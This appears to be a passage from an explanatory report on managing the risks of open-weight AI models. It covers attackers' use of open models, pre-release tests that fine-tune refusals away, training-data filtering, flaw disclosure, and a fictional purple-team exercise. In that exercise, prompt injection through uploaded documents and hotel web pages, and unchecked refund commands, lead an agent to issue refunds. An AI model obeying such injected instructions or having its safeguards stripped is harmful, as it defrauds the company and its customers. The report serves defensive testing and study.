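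But developers can make the same argument for every release. Each new open model raises the baseline for judging the next one, so many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. Meta also promotes Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. That doesn't rule out a stronger Chinese model, but it is hard to advertise a model as a major advance for developers while maintaining that it offers attackers nothing new.

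Meta has considerations besides safety. Kitson reports that Wang expects open models to dominate the field and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes this.

### Attackers with cheap open models

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers were using software, originally written for red teams, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Three officials wrote in NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide illicit access to hosted models.

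Open models were therefore only one of two sources, and neither Martin nor CyberScoop, which also covered the warning, reports how much each contributed. Some criminals evidently get access to hosted models too, but operators can look for resold accounts and close them, which isn't possible with downloaded copies. The rise also began before Meta released Muse Spark Open, so it isn't evidence about that model.

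The NCSC's findings partly support both sides of the argument over added risk. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools offered no capability that a typical attacker lacked, which fits the view that open models add little risk. But attackers could now work faster, more persistently and at low cost, which can raise the number of victims even if no individual attack is novel.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) cites Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said some use older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker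 gave the agent a target and told it to find a way in, with little further instruction. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

Attackers who can succeed by repeating a request don't need to alter the weights. A hosted service could notice the repeated attempts and ban the account, but no one monitors attempts on a private copy.

The organisation under attack can still see what the agent does on its network. The NCSC describes the activity as noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be stealthier. It also believes established security practices could prevent nearly everything it has seen. Unlike the model's developer, the target's blue team has the logs and the authority to make changes. It can replay an AI agent's attack with its own red team, write a rule and run the attack again, even if nobody can do anything about the model the attackers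 used.

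## What developers and deployers of open models can still test together

A developer can attack and repair a model, much as a purple team would, before publishing its weights. Afterwards, the developer can offer deployers fixes and tests, but each deployer decides whether to use them. A deployer can also run a full purple team exercise on its own system. None of these measures gives anyone control over a copy held by a person who wants to misuse it.

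### Attacking the model before release

Until release, the developer has all four conditions for a purple exercise. It holds the only copies, logs every test, and can change the model and attack it again. Besides running jailbreak tests, its own testers need to try removing the model's refusals through further training, because anyone who downloads the weights after release can do the same.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost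 none, and it kept its general abilities. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

For biology, the researchers gave the model a web browser and specialist training material, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. They compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, with browsing.

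The hacking results were weaker. Training on 264 practice challenges brought little or no improvement, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Those results are from mid-2025, and today's open models are much better at hacking.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the high level. OpenAI then published the weights. The tests informed the release decision, whereas a purple exercise would also use them to repair the model.

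Some of the study's choices made gpt-oss look riskier than it was. For example, the researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They may also have missed some risks because the training sets were small, the model's tools were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. A worst-case estimate also becomes outdated, because the weights stay available while attackers' tools and training methods improve.

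Few developers have followed OpenAI's example in public. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The American developer Thinking Machines has since described one for its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company's account, says that four outside organisations tested Inkling before release and that the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. The company found that these versions offered no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open models provide. The attack it describes was milder than OpenAI's, because it removed refusals without also training the models in dangerous skills. The account gives no scores.

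Tests can also delay a release. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back its weights to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. The model scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting flaws, compared with 24.4 for the previous version. Selected security partners evaluated it during the delay, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

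*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this staged release as an example for other developers. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so the praise isn't independent. It also gives no figures for what the extra two weeks achieved. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past the released model's safeguards in most of its simulated tests. A delay keeps the four conditions in place for longer, but it makes the model safer only if the developer uses the time to make effective repairs.

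### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This reduces the need for the four conditions, without restoring any of them, because every copy of the model lacks that knowledge, including copies that no defender can see.

The most detailed public test is in *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. A simple filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

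The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model but did about as well on general tests. The researchers then trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, in about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted learning it, whereas earlier defences added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to get than computing power. They point out that the public collection of biology texts and test questions they used, along with similar sets on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. That collection is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which would take more expertise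 to assemble.

Filtering helps deployers who want to train a model further. Training a filtered model on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, although such training quickly undid a competing defence that the researchers had added after the original training. A travel company could train a filtered model on its booking records without accidentally restoring knowledge of biological threats.

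The protection fails if someone supplies the missing information. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Agents that search the web can find such passages themselves. Adding the competing defence to the filtered models helped against supplied passages, but no combination withstood an attacker who trained the model further and also supplied the passage.

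Filtering training data also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist harmful further training better than models trained on unfiltered text. A model needs no rare technical facts to write insults or to obey an instruction hidden in an email, so filtering is unlikely to help with prompt injection either. Hacking is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate what each needs.

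Removing only some of the data on a subject may achieve little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology tests as expected from its general ability. Filtering can also be too strict. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can waste good data.

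Newer work tries to make the missing knowledge harder to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and repeatedly pushed the model during training to get worse at predicting such text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, an attacker using the 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting other text, though this trade-off improved with model size.

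Nobody has shown publicly that these results hold for a model as large as Muse Spark Open, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models, but the largest of those had only 1.8 billion parameters. The paper also describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by training it on the missing sequences.

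A developer that finds a dangerous document in the training data after release can't repair the published copies of the model. It can filter the data better, but it would then have to train a new model from the start.

### Getting reports and fixes to deployers

When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. With an open model, someone has to report the flaw, someone has to fix it, and then every deployer has to install and test the fix.

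*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for the first of these steps, with standard forms for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way to share each report with all the companies it affects. This sharing is most important for open models, because an email to the developer doesn't reach the companies running the model.

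Existing channels cover only parts of this. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* promises not to sue people who look in good faith for security flaws in the company's systems. But it excludes safety problems in the company's models, which people have to report to a separate email address, and the company pays no rewards. Meta pays for reports about its Muse agent, which it hosts. MITRE invites people to report new threats to ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue can warn many deployers at once, but they still have to fix their own systems.

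Reporting restores some of the developer's view of what happens to its model, but it covers only the flaws that helpful people find and choose to report. A fraudster with a working jailbreak has an incentive to keep it secret.

Numbered versions of a guard model help with the next step. A tester can state exactly which version an attack defeated, and a deployer can install a new version without replacing the main model. The new version gives a willing deployer a repair that it might not be able to make itself. It won't stop a determined misuser, but Tse and colleagues point out that guards still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated attackers.

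There appear to be no published figures on how many deployers install such fixes. The supply of fixes is also uncertain, since Meta's newest guards date from April 2025.

Deployers also need tests to check fixes on their own systems. MITRE (2026) has written scripted attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The tester can choose which model to attack. When MITRE described this work in May, it planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, its free software for simulating attacks. Such scripts make retesting possible again because companies running different versions of a model can all repeat the same attack. However, the scripts have the same weaknesses as other fixed, public tests.

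Developers have fewer shared tests for harmful further training. Casper and colleagues found two toolkits for this, one of them *TamperBench*, but neither covered all the ways of altering a model. Testing every published variant would also take a lot of computing power. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights alone which original model a variant came from. That could help find published variants likely to share a known flaw, but not private variants.

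### A support agent with too many alarms

Deployers can start now with version 4 of the Purple Team Exercise Framework, which includes advice on choosing which parts of an AI system to attack. SCYTHE bases this coverage on ATLAS and on the security non-profit OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The package also contains a ready-made attack plan for AI systems. SCYTHE calls the new material a starting point and gives no results from AI exercises.

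Suppose the travel company now runs a customer support agent on an open model. The agent answers questions, reads documents that customers upload, looks up hotels' web pages and issues refunds. The company and all its figures are fictional. It meets all four conditions for an exercise, as it did with its booking assistant.

The agent receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 1,000 of them are attacks. A guard model catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests.

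| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the flags are correct because of the base-rate problem. If analysts spent two minutes on each flag, they would need about 365 hours a day, which is full-time work for 46 people. Blocking every flagged request would avoid that work but turn away 9,990 genuine customers a day.

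The blue team could make the guard less sensitive, so that it might catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests. It would then flag 1,799 requests a day, 44% of them actual attacks, but miss 200 attacks a day instead of 50.

The team instead changes what happens after a flag. The agent keeps talking to the customer, but staff must approve any refund. If 2% of harmless requests involve refunds, about 200 of the wrongly flagged ones will reach staff each day. Even if all 950 flagged attacks do too, checking them all will take only about five people. The team needs to check the 2% figure against its logs, because the guard may flag refund requests more often than other messages.

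This still leaves the 50 attacks that the guard misses. To find out what they could do, the company holds an exercise.

### Attack, repair and fresh attacks

The two teams choose fraudsters as their adversary and agree in writing on what counts as a successful attack. An attack succeeds if the agent issues a refund against company policy or tells a customer to send money to the attacker. The red team prepares its attacks on a private copy of the model, as a real attacker could, and then runs them on a test copy of the whole system while sharing its screen.

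The teams begin with ordinary requests to check that the guard, the logs and the refund limits work. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends this because otherwise testers can't tell whether an attack beat a control or the control never worked. It also recommends testing each route into the system separately, and single messages separately from longer conversations.

The red team tries 20 attacks by each of five routes. It types single messages with false claims and builds a story over several messages. It uploads a fake medical certificate containing hidden instructions, and plants instructions on a hotel's web page telling the agent to give customers the attacker's bank details. Finally, it bypasses the model and sends the refund service the commands that a hijacked agent might send.

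All 20 of those commands work. The refund rules were only in the agent's written instructions, and the refund service checked nothing. OWASP warns that such instructions don't reliably stop an injection. The logs also show that the guard had scanned only what customers typed, not the certificates or the web pages. The refund service's developers are responsible for adding checks to the service, and the team running the guard is responsible for extending what it scans.

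The refund service now checks that the booking belongs to the customer and sends money only to the original card. The guard scans uploaded documents and web pages, and if it flags a page, the agent answers without using that page. The blue team also trains the guard on the attacks that worked.

The red team repeats its 100 attacks. Then a tester who hasn't seen the repairs writes 100 new ones for the same routes.

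| Route | Successes, first run | Same attacks after the repairs | Fresh attacks after the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single typed message | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Several typed messages | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Uploaded document | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Hotel's web page | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Command to the refund service | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | 47 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 11 of 100 |

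The agent looks almost secure against the repeated attacks, but 11 of the fresh ones succeed. The guard has learned the old attacks better than the techniques behind them, which can also happen to models after adversarial training. The refund service does equally well in both retests because its new rule doesn't depend on how an attacker words a request. Like the manufacturer's 83%, the 11% applies only to the attacks tested.

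Longer conversations remain a problem. The fall from seven successes to five could easily be luck, and the refund service can't check whether a customer who asks for their own money back is lying about an illness. The company therefore requires staff approval for every refund outside the normal terms, even if the guard hasn't flagged the conversation. The next retest needs another new set of attacks, because the team has now seen these.

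The blue team also runs the retrained guard on a day of requests that it believes were harmless. The share wrongly flagged has risen from 1% to 1.3%, which adds about 3,000 flags a day. Under the old procedure, which blocked every flagged request, the company would have turned away that many more customers. Under the new one, only about 60 of the added flags involve refunds and reach staff, so the company accepts the change.

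The company can also add an alert for accounts that trigger the guard repeatedly. This would catch attackers who practise on the live agent, but not those who perfect an attack on their own copy of the model and use it once. The figure of 1,000 attacks a day is an estimate, because the company can count only the attacks that someone has recognised.

After the exercise, the company sends the successful attacks to the developers of the model and the guard, who can use them to train the next versions. Other deployers may have the same weakness in their refund services, but the developers can't fix it by changing the model's weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again whenever they make a material change to a model's training, tools or method of release. The travel company has the same reason to repeat its exercise, including the tests on harmless requests, before it installs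 a new version.
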